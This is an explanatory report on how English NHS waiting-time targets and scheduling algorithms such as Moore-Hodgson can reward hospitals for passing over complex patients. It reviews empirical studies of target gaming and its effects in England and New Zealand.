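# Waiting-time targets, scheduling algorithms and the exclusion of complex patients

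## How waiting-time targets work and what patient selection means

A waiting-time target is a rule that a set share of patients should reach some point in their care, such as treatment or discharge, within a fixed time. Governments use these targets to shorten queues in publicly funded health systems and usually judge each hospital by a single published percentage, its headline measure. Patient selection is the choice, by a hospital or its staff, of whom to treat and in what order. Selection can affect the headline measure because some patients take much more time than others. A hospital can raise its percentage by working faster or by treating more of the patients who need little time, and the published figure may look the same either way.

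The two most important waiting-time targets in England's National Health Service (NHS) are the four-hour standard for emergency departments, known in Britain as accident and emergency (A&E), and the 18-week standard for planned care. Planned care means the operations and specialist appointments that people join a waiting list for after a referral, usually from a general practitioner (GP).

### The four-hour standard

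In the NHS Plan of 2000, the government promised that by 2004 nobody would wait more than four hours in A&E from arrival to admission, transfer or discharge. The first milestone was 75% of patients by March 2002, and the health minister David Lammy reported to Parliament that 77% had spent four hours or less (Hansard, 2002). A 90% milestone followed. In 2005 the government set an operating standard of 98%, and in June 2010 it announced a cut to 95%. *The impact of changing the 4 h emergency access standard* examines the effects of that cut. The 95% standard remains in the NHS Constitution, but since 2023 NHS England, the service's national management body, has worked to lower interim targets. The latest is 85% by 2028–29, compared with 74.9% achieved in 2025–26, according to the National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026).

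NHS England's *A&E Attendances and Emergency Admissions Monthly Return Definitions* (2020) set out when the four-hour clock starts and stops. It starts when the patient arrives, which in practice means when a receptionist or the clinician doing the first assessment records them. For a patient who comes by ambulance, it starts at handover to hospital staff or 15 minutes after the ambulance arrives, whichever is earlier. It stops when the patient leaves the department for a ward, an operating theatre or another organisation's care, or when clinicians finish treating a patient who can go home. A stay of exactly four hours meets the target, but a stay even one second longer breaches it.

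A trip to the X-ray room does not stop the clock if the patient comes back to wait for a bed, and a trolley in a corridor does not count as a ward. An observation ward beside the emergency department counts if patients there have much the same experience as on any other ward. The checklist for this includes washing facilities, secure storage for belongings and hot meals.

The denominator is the number of unplanned attendances in the period, so someone who comes twice counts twice, and a sprained wrist counts the same as a stroke. Each attendance either meets the target or breaches it, so a stay of five hours lowers the percentage as much as a stay of fifteen. The King's Fund's *What does the NHS England review of waiting times mean* discusses this weakness but adds that staff do not simply give up on patients who have breached.

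Each attendance is at one of three types of department. Type 1 is the kind most people picture, a consultant-led department (one run by senior specialist doctors) that is open 24 hours a day and has full resuscitation facilities. Type 2 is also consultant-led but handles a single specialty, such as eyes or teeth. Type 3 treats minor illness and injury, and consists mainly of GP-led urgent treatment centres open at least 12 hours a day. The national headline measure combines all three types, although the National Audit Office put performance in 2025–26 at 60.9% for type 1 and around 96% or above for the other two.

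Where a patient is sent therefore affects the percentage, because each route is counted differently. If a nurse at the door of a type 1 department directs a patient to an urgent treatment centre on the same site, the hospital reports one type 3 attendance, with the clock running from the first arrival. If the nurse instead sends the patient directly to same-day emergency care, a unit for people who need investigation or treatment but probably not a night in hospital, the visit does not count in the A&E figures. If the patient has a blood test in A&E before going to that unit, the visit counts as a type 1 attendance. Any of these decisions may be right for the patient.

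### The 18-week standard

Under the planned-care standard, at least 92% of the pathways on the waiting list should have been there for under 18 weeks. A pathway is one referral for one condition, so a person with a hip problem and a heart problem may have two. The standard is based on regulations from 2012, and *Referral to treatment consultant-led waiting times* (2022) contains the accompanying national rules for starting and stopping the waiting-time clock.

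Under the guidance hospitals follow, NHS England's *Recording and reporting referral to treatment (RTT) waiting times* (2025), the waiting-time clock normally starts on the day the hospital receives the referral. It stops when the first definitive treatment starts, which for an operation means the day of admission. If the hospital admits someone and then cancels the surgery because no theatre is free or the patient has a chest infection, the clock keeps running. Hospitals have not been allowed to pause it since October 2015.

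The clock can stop without treatment if the patient declines what the hospital offers, or if a clinician decides not to treat, to return care to the GP, or to watch the condition for a while ("active monitoring"). A patient who misses, without notice, a first appointment that the hospital clearly communicated is removed from both the numerator and the denominator. These removals can be proper, but they can also hide people who still need care.

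The four-hour percentage is based on emergency visits, most of them completed, while the 18-week percentage is based on every pathway on which treatment has not begun by the last day of the month. A pathway that passes 18 weeks therefore counts against the hospital at every month end until its clock stops, whereas an emergency breach counts only once. Hospitals still report the waits of patients they have treated, but those figures have not been part of the standard since 2015. The government has pledged to restore the standard by July 2029, and The Health Foundation's *Two years down, three to go* (2026) examines progress towards that pledge.

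### Who counts as complex

A patient is complex, in the sense relevant to these targets, when staff can expect to need more time, people or beds for them than for others with the same main complaint or procedure. A hip replacement takes longer than a cataract operation, but that does not make every hip patient complex. Complexity is also different from urgency. Many complex patients can safely wait, and some very urgent ones move through a hospital quickly because everyone knows what to do.

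Two people might come to A&E after a fall. One is 25, has a swollen wrist and will probably need only an X-ray and a splint. The other is 84, takes a blood thinner, seems confused and lives alone. She needs a head scan, blood tests and an assessment of why she fell, then either a bed or support at home. Much of this is outside the emergency doctors' control. The National Audit Office's *Improving Emergency Care in England* (2004) traced the remaining delays to a lack of beds when they were needed, waits for a specialist's opinion and gaps in psychiatric cover. It also noted that patients with more complex needs included many older people and some with mental health needs.

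The clock rules include an example from surgery. Mr K is on the orthopaedic list for his hip when the clinic discovers that he has angina, chest pain caused by a poor blood supply to the heart. The clinic refers him to a cardiologist, which starts a second clock for his heart while the clock for his hip keeps running. He may now need heart tests, an anaesthetist's review and perhaps a critical-care bed, all within the same 18 weeks that a fit patient gets.

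NHS England lets 8% of pathways exceed the 18-week limit, partly to allow for patients who should wait longer on clinical grounds. This gives Mr K's hospital some room, but the guidance expressly excludes "clinically complex patients who can and should start treatment within 18 weeks" from this margin, so being difficult to treat is not in itself a reason to wait.

### Priority, cream-skimming, gaming and skimping

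An auditor has to distinguish between several possible explanations when a complex patient waits a long time or leaves too soon.

Clinical priority is the legitimate reason for making a patient wait longer. NHS England describes good list management as treating patients by clinical priority and then in the order in which they joined the list. It is appropriate if someone with a dangerous condition is treated before Mr K, or if his hip operation is delayed because his cardiologist wants his heart treated first. A useful test is whether the clinicians would have made the same decision if nobody had been measuring waiting times.

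Cream-skimming fails that test. Suppose a fit patient with the same hip problem and urgency joined the list after Mr K, and the hospital books that patient first because two such operations fit into a morning and Mr K's would fill most of it. A manager with a half-empty theatre session may make this choice weekly, intending no harm and thinking of it as good management. The hospital excludes Mr K if it keeps passing him over, refuses him, or takes him off the list while he still needs the operation.

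Gaming a target improves the reported figure without improving care, often by changing how waits are recorded. Two of the most common methods, according to BBC News' *Does the four-hour A&E target matter?*, are keeping ambulances queuing outside so that the clock does not start, and moving patients to an assessment ward next door so that it stops. Under the 15-minute ambulance rule in the 2020 definitions, hospitals gain little from the first. The second is harder to judge, because a good observation ward is better for a frail patient than a crowded A&E, and the hospital may legitimately stop the clock there.

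A department can also save time by giving a patient less care. The 84-year-old's doctor could send her home after three hours and fifty minutes, having treated her bruises but not found out why she fell. The department would have accepted her into the queue, recorded her times truthfully and met the limit. Audits of refusals and timestamps would therefore miss the problem, which might show up only in what happens to her afterwards.

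Health economists have had names for most of this behaviour for decades. Ellis (1998), in *Creaming, Skimping and Dumping*, modelled two providers competing for patients who differ in severity, and defined three strategies:

- creaming is giving too many services to low-severity patients;
- skimping is giving too few to high-severity patients;
- dumping is avoiding high-severity patients outright.

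Providers who are reimbursed for their costs over-provide to all patients, while those paid a price fixed in advance cream the mild cases and skimp on the severe ones. In the model, whenever providers dump patients by refusing to treat them, they also skimp, so an auditor who finds refusals has good reason to look closely at the care of the complex patients who were accepted.

Ellis uses "creaming" to mean overserving easy patients, while "cream-skimming" usually means preferring them. His model is also about payment, not waiting. A uniform time limit resembles a fixed price because hard and easy cases get the same allowance, but this analogy is not evidence about any actual hospital. Selection also takes effort, since someone has to work out which patients will take longer and then act on it, so a hospital with a strong incentive to select may still not do so.

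### What schedulers and triage tools do

Software can reduce that effort considerably, sometimes without anyone intending it. A scheduler is a program that proposes who gets which appointment or theatre slot. Its inputs are the waiting list, with each patient's procedure, urgency and clock start; the available sessions, with their surgeons, equipment and beds; and an estimate of each case's length. It produces a draft plan, such as four named patients in a given order for Tuesday morning, which a booking clerk or manager can accept or change. Many schedulers build the plan to maximise or minimise a quantity called the objective, such as idle theatre minutes or the number of breaches at the end of the month.

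A triage tool works earlier, assessing how urgent a patient is or which service should see them. It uses information such as age, main complaint, pulse, blood pressure and answers to set questions, or the text of a GP's referral letter, to produce an urgency category or a suggested destination. In A&E, the suggested destination can also determine whether the visit counts as type 1, type 3 or not at all.

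Many of these tools involve no machine learning. A scheduler may just sort patients by urgency, then by clock start, and fill each session using the surgeon's average time for the procedure. In the Manchester Triage System, which many emergency departments use, a nurse follows flowcharts written by experts to assign each patient to one of five urgency categories. A machine-learning tool derives its estimates from past records. It might fit a formula to several years of operations and use it to predict the length of the next one from the procedure, the surgeon and the patient's age, weight and other illnesses.

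Even a simple rule that fills gaps with short cases can disadvantage complex patients, without any machine learning. Machine learning can distinguish more finely between patients. The surgeon's average would give Mr K and the fit patient the same 90 minutes, while a learned estimate might give them 130 and 75. A program designed to fit more operations into a morning could then use that difference to select the fit patient over Mr K.

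### Faster care or a different mix

An improving percentage can still reflect real gains, including for very sick patients. In 2002, before the four-hour standard took hold, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in A&E. By April to June 2004, only 5.3% did, according to the National Audit Office. The economists Gruber, Hoe and Stoye later estimated that the target had cut the average wait by about 20 minutes in 2011–13. *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*, the Institute for Fiscal Studies' summary of their work, reports that the target also reduced deaths, mostly among people with serious and time-sensitive conditions such as sepsis and stroke. But the gains were uneven. In 2004, 23% of patients who needed admission, many of them older, still spent more than four hours in A&E, the same share as for all patients in 2002.

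The percentage of patients seen within the limit can also rise without anyone waiting less. Suppose a department has 600 simple attendances a week, of which 95% meet the limit, and 400 complex ones, of which 60% do, so that 81% meet it overall. If the mix shifts to 700 simple and 300 complex attendances, and waiting times within each group stay the same, the overall figure rises to 84.5%. The shift may have an innocent cause, such as a new clinic elsewhere that suits frail patients better, or the hospital may have found ways to avoid seeing them.

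When the headline waiting-time figure improves after a hospital adopts a scheduler or triage tool, the people who run, approve or audit the tool must check whether waits fell for everyone or the mix of patients treated changed. To do this, they need separate waiting times for simple and complex patients, and the number of each the hospital treated, from before and after it adopted the tool.

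## Working out which patients a target rewards

An auditor can work out which patients a target rewards before looking at any hospital's records, using the formula for the headline measure, the time each patient needs and the staff time available. The result doesn't depend on anyone's motives, so a percentage target can push complex patients to the back of the queue even in a hospital where everyone means well.

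### Five patients and one clinician

Suppose five equally urgent patients arrive together, one clinician is on duty, and the target allows 240 minutes for each patient. The patients need 30, 40, 50, 60 and 150 minutes of the clinician's time. That adds up to 330 minutes, so at least one patient will miss the target whatever the clinician does.

If the clinician takes the four short cases first, the last of them leaves after 180 minutes. The long case then runs from minute 180 to minute 330 and breaches the target by 90 minutes. Four of the five patients, or 80%, are on time.

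If the clinician starts with the long case, that patient leaves at minute 150 and the next two at 180 and 220. The last two leave late, at 270 and 330, so only 60% are on time. No other order that finishes the long case within the limit gets more patients out on time, because the long case leaves only 90 minutes for the others, and the three shortest of those need 120.

Either way the clinician works for 330 minutes and treats all five people. The whole difference of 20 percentage points comes from the order.

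Treating the short cases first cuts the average time to leave from 230 minutes to 146 and makes one person late instead of two. Many clinicians would defend it for a single batch of patients. But the late patient is always the one who needs the most time, and in a real department new patients arrive before that person's turn comes.

Suppose three more people arrive at minute 180, needing 40, 45 and 60 minutes, each with a limit that expires at minute 420. The long case can no longer finish on time. If the clinician treats it first, it ends at minute 330 and the last newcomer finishes at minute 475, after the limit, so six of the eight patients (75%) are on time. If the clinician treats the newcomers first, all three meet the limit and the figure rises to 87.5%, but the long case does not end until minute 475. If three more such patients arrive just as the clinician turns to the long case,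 putting it off again will give the higher percentage.

### The Moore-Hodgson algorithm

Scheduling theorists solved the general version of this problem in the 1960s. They imagined a set of jobs, each with its own length and deadline, and one machine to do them on, and asked which order makes the fewest jobs late. Moore's 1968 paper, *An n Job, One Machine Sequencing Algorithm*, gave a method. A short supplement to it described a faster one, which Moore credited to T. J. Hodgson, as Menezes and Plaxton (2026) recount in *Moore's Greedy Algorithm for Minimizing the Number of Late Jobs*. The faster method, now the Moore-Hodgson algorithm, goes as follows:

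1. Sort the jobs by deadline, earliest first.
2. Add the next job to the end of the plan.
3. If that job would finish after its deadline, delete the longest job in the plan, which may be the new one or one accepted earlier.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every job has had its turn, then put the deleted jobs at the end in any order.

Suppose the long case comes first among the five patients. The algorithm adds it to the plan, then adds the 30-minute and 40-minute cases, for a total of 220 minutes. The 50-minute case would bring the total to 270, past the limit, so the algorithm removes the longest job, the 150-minute one. The remaining cases then fit easily. The long case would not have been helped by arriving an hour before the others. Its deadline would then be at minute 180, and the algorithm would still add it first and remove it at the same step.

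Deleting the longest job works because every late job counts the same, while removing a longer job frees more time. Moore's own method gets the same number of jobs done on time by taking jobs from shortest to longest and keeping each one that fits. Of all the ways to reach that maximum, it also finds one with the least total work, a property that Menezes and Plaxton set out to explain. In a hospital, that would mean reaching the best possible percentage with the set of patients who need the least treatment in total.

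The algorithm uses only lengths and deadlines, not illness, age or frailty. But a complex patient is by definition likely to take longer, so the algorithm can exclude complex patients on length alone. A hospital can get the same result without this algorithm. Only one group of four among the five patients fits into 240 minutes, so any schedule that reaches 80% leaves out the long case, whether a nurse plans it on a whiteboard or an optimiser computes it.

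The problem is so easy to solve because every job counts as one. *Elements of Scheduling* (Lawler, Lenstra and Shmoys, 2020) illustrates this with a story about circling an airport in fog, in a very small plane, among planes that were running low on fuel. Air traffic controllers could quickly compute the landing order that minimised the number of crashes, which counts a small plane the same as a large one. Minimising the number of deaths is a much harder problem in general, because each plane has to be weighted by its passengers.

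The Moore-Hodgson algorithm can handle weights only if longer jobs never have larger weights than shorter ones. A hospital that wanted complex patients to count for more would need a slower method. The book gives one whose number of steps grows with the number of jobs times the sum of their weights. For 50 patients with weights between one and five, that is at most about 12,500 steps, which is trivial for a computer.

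### How much a breached patient still counts

*Elements of Scheduling* says that if a job is going to be late, "it might as well be arbitrarily late". A job counts only if it finishes on time, so delaying a late job further doesn't lower the score. There is therefore always a best plan in which every late job comes after every punctual one.

Once a patient's wait has breached the four-hour standard, spending another half-hour of a doctor's time on them cannot improve the headline percentage, because the length of the breach does not count. Spending that half-hour on someone who has been there for three hours might improve it. Doctors still have many other reasons to treat the first patient.

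The patient loses this weight before the breach. The 150-minute case has to start by minute 90 to finish within four hours. After that, treating the patient promptly does not improve the percentage, although the record will show the patient as within the limit for another two and a half hours. An auditor who looks for neglect only after the four-hour mark will miss that period.

Edwards and Black warn in the editorial *Targets* that, under the 18-week standard, some patients may wait much longer once they pass 18 weeks, because their treatment time then "ceases to influence the reported performance". The length of their wait no longer affects the reported figure, but their presence on the list still does. If 90 of the 100 pathways on a list are under 18 weeks, treating one patient who has waited longer than that raises the share to 90 out of 99, or 90.9%, while treating one who has waited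 less lowers it to 89 out of 99, or 89.9%.

Treating a patient who has waited more than 18 weeks improves a hospital's result on the target by the same amount whether the wait was 19 weeks or 49, and whether the operation takes one hour or four. A hospital short of theatre time therefore gains most on the target by treating the patients past 18 weeks who need the shortest operations.

A different denominator can reverse the incentive. Until 2015 hospitals also had to show that 90% of the patients they admitted had waited less than 18 weeks. Rob Findlay, who writes about the management of NHS waiting lists, pointed out that a hospital therefore had to admit nine short waiters for every long waiter. A hospital that wanted to clear 20 long waiters in a month had to admit 180 short waiters as well. Findlay (2014), in *England is stuck with complex and perverse waiting times targets*, called this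 a penalty on hospitals that tried to do the right thing. Under the present formula, treating those 20 long waiters would raise the percentage.

### One waiting list under five rules

Findlay (2019), in *Managing to the RTT target*, later tested several targets on the same made-up waiting list. (RTT, or referral to treatment, is the NHS's name for the wait that the 18-week standard covers.) The hospital knows the weeks waited, urgency and expected theatre time for each of the 27 patients on the list. For simplicity, the only constraint is that the hospital has 480 minutes of theatre time for the coming week.

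One urgent patient is about to exceed the safe waiting time. Findlay has this patient treated under every rule to keep the comparison fair, but notes that a manager who cared only about the target would have reason to leave even this patient waiting. The rules differ in how they fill the rest of the week.

| Booking rule | Result at the end of the week | Longest-waiting patient treated? |
| --- | --- | --- |
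| Broad date order | Longest wait 19.3 weeks, average wait 6.12 weeks | Yes |
| Highest share within 18 weeks | 96.6% within 18 weeks, 80 theatre minutes unused | No |
| Shortest list | List cut from 27 patients to 24 | No |
| Lowest average wait | Average wait 6.06 weeks | No |
| Lowest 92nd-centile wait | Same patients, and so same result, as for the lowest average | No |

The longest-waiting patient also needs a long operation, and this explains most of the last column. To maximise the share within 18 weeks, Findlay treats three patients who are past the limit but leaves out the one who has waited longest, because that operation would take as much time as the next two combined. Two more patients would fit into the remaining 80 minutes. Both have waited less than 18 weeks, though, so treating them would lower the percentage, and a sixth of the week's theatre time goes to waste. (The 96.6%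 matches 28 patients out of 29, so the calculation seems to include people who joined the list during the week.)

A real manager would probably not leave a theatre empty, and the waste arises partly from planning only one week ahead. The short waiters are moving closer to 18 weeks, so a manager planning for the next two months would have some reason to treat them now. Planning further ahead helps the longest waiter less. That patient might get a turn the following week, as Findlay says, but on many lists other patients keep passing 18 weeks and would still take precedence over the heavier case.

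A hospital keeps its waiting list shortest by treating the smallest cases first. If enough small cases kept arriving, the patient who had waited longest might never have the operation, while the shrinking list would make the hospital appear to be keeping up with demand. ASMS's *Unmet and Unseen* (2026), a report from New Zealand's union for senior hospital doctors, raises the possibility that hospitals there are putting minor procedures before major ones to shorten their lists.

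To minimise the average wait, Findlay selects three people who have waited less than 15 weeks and whose operations together take as long as the longest waiter's. This shortens the average by 0.06 weeks compared with date order, or about ten hours per patient. He had expected to find the best selection by dividing each patient's weeks waited by their theatre minutes and taking the highest scores. That came close, but he needed Solver, Excel's optimisation tool, to find the best one. A booking clerk would be unlikely to find this selection by hand, but a scheduling algorithm given the same objective would search for it every week.

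The 92nd-centile wait is the wait that 92% of patients on the list do not exceed. This measure has no cut-off at 18 weeks, so the hospital gains from shortening many different waits. But it doesn't change with how much longer the other 8% wait, which is about two people on a list of 27.

Findlay, who argues for date order, constructed the list himself. If the longest-waiting patient had needed only a short operation, most of the other rules would probably have treated that patient too. The example therefore shows how these targets can exclude a complex patient, but not how often hospitals let this happen. Its more useful finding may be that date order achieved almost the same share of patients within 18 weeks as the rule designed to maximise that share, with an average wait only slightly longer than the minimum. Even date order was not entirely neutral, since Findlay filled the last gap in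 the week with a small case that had not waited as long.

### When the incentive weakens

Spare capacity removes the incentive to put off the long case. If a second clinician joins the first, one can take the 150-minute and 60-minute patients and the other can take the remaining three, so everyone leaves within 240 minutes.

A rule that J. R. Jackson published in 1955 makes the point more general. If some order lets one person or machine finish a set of jobs on time, doing them in order of deadline will too. Even when some jobs must be late, deadline order keeps the worst delay as short as possible. *Elements of Scheduling* notes that the rule works without knowing how long the jobs will take. A scheduler that books strictly by deadline therefore needs predicted treatment times only to avoid overfilling a session, while one that maximises the number of patients treated on time needs them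 to decide whom to leave out.

English hospitals have little spare capacity for planned care. The government met its interim target of 65% of patients within 18 weeks in 2026, but that is far below the full target of 92%. Edwards and Black expect dysfunction to be endemic where a target is too far beyond what the system can deliver. They also observe that a hospital with no chance of meeting a target may direct its efforts elsewhere. If so, the pressure to select patients may be greatest in hospitals that are short of capacity but close enough to the target that a few patients could decide whether they meet it.

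The incentive also weakens when patients need similar amounts of time. Suppose the five patients needed 60, 62, 64, 66 and 78 minutes, again 330 in total. The clinician could finish any three of them within 240 minutes but never four, so including the 78-minute patient would not lower the percentage. Because the target counts whole patients, small differences in length often have no effect on the result. Where several jobs have exactly the same length, Menezes and Plaxton show that a planner can choose among them by some other measure, such as clinical priority, and still finish the maximum number on time.

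The effect depends on how long the planner expects each operation to take. The surgeon's average gives the fit patient and Mr K the same expected length, whereas a learned estimate gives Mr K a longer one and so creates a reason to choose the fit patient. Better predictions can therefore make the exclusion of complex patients worse, even if they are unbiased.

Capping the longest wait limits how badly any one patient can fare. Heeger, Hermelin and colleagues (2024), in *Minimizing the Number of Tardy Jobs and Maximal Tardiness*, explain the need for a cap with the example of a pizzeria that gives late pizzas away free. If the owners minimise only the number of late deliveries, customers whose pizzas are late may wait a very long time. The owners could instead set a maximum delay and minimise the number of late pizzas within it. They could also minimise the worst delay first and then the number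 of late pizzas, or minimise a weighted sum of the two.

In the earlier example with eight patients, a rule that nobody may finish more than two hours late would require the long case to end by minute 360, and therefore start by minute 210. Treating even the shortest of the newcomers first would keep the clinician busy until minute 220, so the long case would have to start at once. The share of patients who finish on time would then fall from 87.5% to 75%, which a hospital judged only by that headline measure would see purely as a loss.

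The limit also has to be short enough to protect complex patients. When Findlay wrote in 2019, English hospitals had a separate duty to treat everyone within 52 weeks, which his example leaves aside. A limit that long gives a complex patient no protection for the first 34 weeks after the 18-week mark.

Heeger and colleagues proved that combining the two aims makes the scheduling problem NP-complete, so no known method quickly finds the best plan for every list. However, they cite earlier tests on lists of up to 200 jobs, in which the best shortcut method for one version of the problem came within 1% of the optimum on average. A supplier who says that a limit on waits is too hard to compute is probably wrong.

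### Goodhart's law and the multitask model

Social scientists have described the same difficulty in more general terms. The economist Charles Goodhart studied the British government's attempt to control inflation through money-supply targets and concluded that a pattern in past data usually breaks down once officials start using it for control. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) applied this idea, known as Goodhart's law, to the targets of the English health service.

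When a high share of a hospital's patients are within the 18-week target, waits are usually reasonable for everybody. Once managers book patients in order to raise that share, it becomes a poorer guide to how long the other patients wait. In Findlay's example, two booking rules give almost the same percentage, but the most demanding case gets an operation under only one of them.

Bevan and Hood trace gaming to motive and opportunity. They sort managers and clinicians into "saints", "honest triers", "reactive gamers" and "rational maniacs", and expect gaming only from the last two groups. Patient selection that results from a scheduler's calculations does not fit this scheme very well. An honest trier who routinely accepts the scheduler's plan will pass over the same complex patients as a gamer would, while recording every wait truthfully. An investigation that looks for bad faith could clear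 the hospital completely.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) provided the standard economic model of why this happens. In one of its examples, a homeowner hires a building contractor, who divides attention between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and qualities such as care over detail, which the homeowner cannot. The contractor's effort depends only on the total attention given, so a minute spent on either is equally tiring.

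If the homeowner pays a bonus for punctuality, however small, the contractor earns extra money only for time spent on speed, and so moves all their attention from care to speed. In the model, a job done with no care at all is worthless, and the contractor will willingly do some work for a flat fee. The homeowner therefore does best to offer no bonus, even though punctuality is valuable and easy to measure.

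Clinicians similarly have to divide their time between quick and complex patients, and the headline measure counts patients rather than hours of care. But the model's conclusion is too strong for hospitals. Clinicians have a professional duty to every patient, and the four-hour standard appears to have reduced deaths among seriously ill people, which would be surprising if it had drawn all attention away from them.

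Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for a more hopeful case, in which work on the measured task makes the unmeasured one easier, so rewarding the first also helps the second. Freeing ward beds earlier in the day is plausibly an example, because it shortens waits in A&E and gets frail patients who need admission out of the department sooner. Scheduling 30-minute cases first is not an example, because it doesn't help the patient who needs 150 minutes.

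## Checking for selection in emergency departments

Complex patients breach the four-hour standard more often than others in any emergency department, whether or not anyone is selecting patients. Bobrovitz, Lasserson and Briggs (2017), in *Who breaches the four-hour emergency department wait time target?*, analysed 374,459 visits to a large department in Oxford between 2008 and 2013. Among patients who referred themselves, 5.2% breached, compared with 12.3% of those sent by a GP, an ambulance crew or someone else. After adjustment for age, time of arrival and season, the odds of breaching were almost five times as high for patients who needed a CT, MRI or ultrasound scan on top of X-rays and laboratory tests as for patients who needed no tests.

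An 84-year-old who needs a head scan after a fall would be likely to breach the time limit even in a department that treated everyone strictly by urgency, so a high breach rate among such patients isn't enough to show selection. An auditor needs to find a difference in how staff treat them that is due to the time limit rather than their illness. The easiest place to look is the record of when patients leave.

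### Departures just before the limit

Locker and Mason (2005), in *Analysis of the distribution of time that patients spend in emergency departments*, studied English departments as the four-hour standard was taking hold. Among patients admitted to a ward, they found a peak in departures just before the limit. Medical need would not produce a peak at that point, so staff must have been responding to the time limit.

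Admitted patients are usually sicker than those who go home, so the cluster of their departures just before the limit is some evidence that departments had not given up on them. If departments had given up, these patients would have left whenever a bed became free, often hours late, and there would be no cluster. But the same cluster would appear if staff had left admitted patients until last and then hurried them to any ward with space.

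Mason and colleagues later followed 15 hospitals with high, middling and low results over four years and 735,588 visits. The share of patients leaving within four hours rose from 83.9% to 96.3%, and the median stay of admitted patients fell by 25 minutes, according to the summary in the systematic review *Emergency department crowding*. A hospital that was neglecting admitted patients to improve its four-hour figure would be unlikely to cut their typical stay by that much, although a median can fall while the longest waits get longer. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the improvement was due to the target.

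### What the four-hour limit did for sick patients

*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) provides the best evidence that a time limit can help sick patients. It uses records of 24.7 million visits to 184 major emergency departments in England between April 2011 and March 2013. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed the 95% target in a given week paid a fine of about $300 for each patient who had stayed past the limit, roughly twice what it earned from an average visit.

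Every English hospital faced the same target, and there was no systematic data on waits from before it. The economists therefore had to estimate what waits would have been without the target from the shape of the figures themselves:

1. They counted how many patients left in each ten-minute interval after arrival.
2. They fitted a smooth curve to the counts below 180 minutes and above 400 minutes, ignoring everything in between.
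3. They took the curve's path across the gap as the pattern that would have occurred without a limit.

They chose the lower end, 180 minutes, by eye because the real figures began to change sharply there. They set the upper end at 400 minutes because, with that limit, the surplus of departures before four hours matched the shortfall after it.

On this estimate, the target shortened the average stay by 7 minutes across all patients and by 21 minutes, or 8%, for those in the 180-to-400-minute window. Patients who left before the limit only because of the target left 59 minutes earlier on average. The most often quoted figure, 21 minutes, applies only to patients in the window.

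Estimating the target's effect on treatment and survival was harder. The patients whose departures shifted to before the limit were sicker than those who would have left by then anyway, so admissions and deaths in the last hour before the limit would have looked higher even if the target had changed nobody's care. Gruber and colleagues calculated how much of the difference came from this change in case mix and attributed the rest to the target.

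They found that the target raised the admission rate for these patients by 4.6 percentage points, or 12%. About three-quarters of the extra patients admitted would otherwise have gone home. They detected no increase in procedures or nights in hospital, and concluded that many of these admissions were "placeholders" to avoid breaching the target. Even so, hospitals received about $126 more per patient for inpatient care, and total costs over 30 days rose by around 5%.

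Deaths within 30 days fell by 0.4 percentage points, or 14% of the expected number. The relative reduction shrank to about 3% after a year. If the benefit lasted only a year, the policy cost about $43,000 per year of life saved. The version published in an economics journal (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) has the same 21-minute and 14% estimates.

Gruber and colleagues found that, across 36 groups of diagnoses, waits and deaths both fell most for the most severe conditions. If departments had met the target by favouring easy patients, the benefits should have gone mainly to people with minor conditions. They also found that, compared with other days, days with crowded wards had fewer extra admissions but a similar fall in deaths, which suggests that patients benefited from the shorter wait rather than from being admitted. In a summary for the economics website VoxEU, they acknowledged that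 this comparison doesn't prove cause and effect.

They also tested for selection directly. Patients whose stays were shortened to meet the limit were about as old as those who stayed past it and about as likely to have come by ambulance. Their recorded history of other illnesses was about 4% worse, so if staff favoured anyone, it was the less healthy. One reason for the similarity may be that staff rarely had much choice about whom to prioritise. In a typical hour, a hospital had only three or four patients approaching the limit and about as many doctors on duty.

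The study found that when more people in the department were close to four hours, new arrivals who could expect to stay between three and four hours waited longer, but those likely to leave sooner did not. Staff seem to have shifted their attention to patients about to breach the target from similar patients who had more time left. This is different from favouring patients with simple problems over those with complex ones.

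An auditor cannot use this method to detect the neglect of patients who have already breached by several hours, because it assumes that the target had no effect on anyone who stayed beyond 400 minutes. The hospitals in the study were also working to a much stricter target than today's. Around 24% of visits ended in admission, so a department that could let only 5% of its patients breach had to get most of the admitted ones out on time. A department that needs only 76% of its patients to leave on time could in principle let every admitted patient breach and still meet its target. The fall in deaths is strong evidence for a strict target, but a lenient one may not have the same effect.

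### Short-stay and same-day units

In 2009 New Zealand set a target for 95% of emergency patients to leave the department within six hours. In *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target*, Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues (2019) studied four hospitals that handled over a quarter of the country's emergency visits. They compared records from 2007 to 2012 and used 68 interviews with clinicians and managers.

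The researchers looked for three signs of gaming. The first was an excess of stays recorded as exactly 360 minutes, which suggests that staff were writing down the limit instead of the real time. The second was a cluster of admitted patients leaving in the last 15 minutes before the limit. The third was the number of patients with a recorded stay of 15 minutes or less. Many of these patients had come by GP referral and gone straight to a short-stay unit, where staff observe patients for some hours without necessarily admitting them to a main ward.

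| Hospital | Within six hours, April–June 2009 | Within six hours, October–December 2012 | Signs of gaming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80.7% | 94.9% | Largest heap before the limit; steepest early rise in stays of exactly 360 minutes |
| 2 | 78.7% | 96.2% | Rounding to 360 minutes began early, after the hospital set its own target in 2008 |
| 3 | 62.6% | 84.8% | Both signs grew slowly at first, then faster after 2011 |
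| 4 | 55.5% | 97.8% | As hospital 3, but with a sharper late rise; 24% of patients recorded as staying 15 minutes or less in 2012 |

In 2009 only hospital 2 had a visible heap before the limit, and it was small, but by 2012 all four hospitals had one. Meanwhile, the hospitals were opening or enlarging short-stay units, where they could put patients who were about to breach the limit. Tenbensel and colleagues concluded that gaming grew after the hospitals had made the real improvements that the target prompted.

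Hospital 1 had the largest heap even though it started closest to the target, so the weakest performers did not necessarily cheat most. It had also spent the least on meeting the target, about $6 per visit against $32 at hospital 4, but four hospitals are too few to show a causal link between spending and heaping. Motives differed among the hospitals that gamed most, but in each case the researchers traced the gaming more to senior managers' strategies than to individual doctors and nurses. Nobody outside the hospitals was checking the recorded times.

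Recorded lengths of stay seem more accurate in England. Gruber and colleagues checked their last digits and estimated that staff had miscoded fewer than 1% of them. That rules out widespread rounding, but staff could still use short-stay units to meet the target, because the record is accurate if a patient really moves to one after three hours and fifty minutes.

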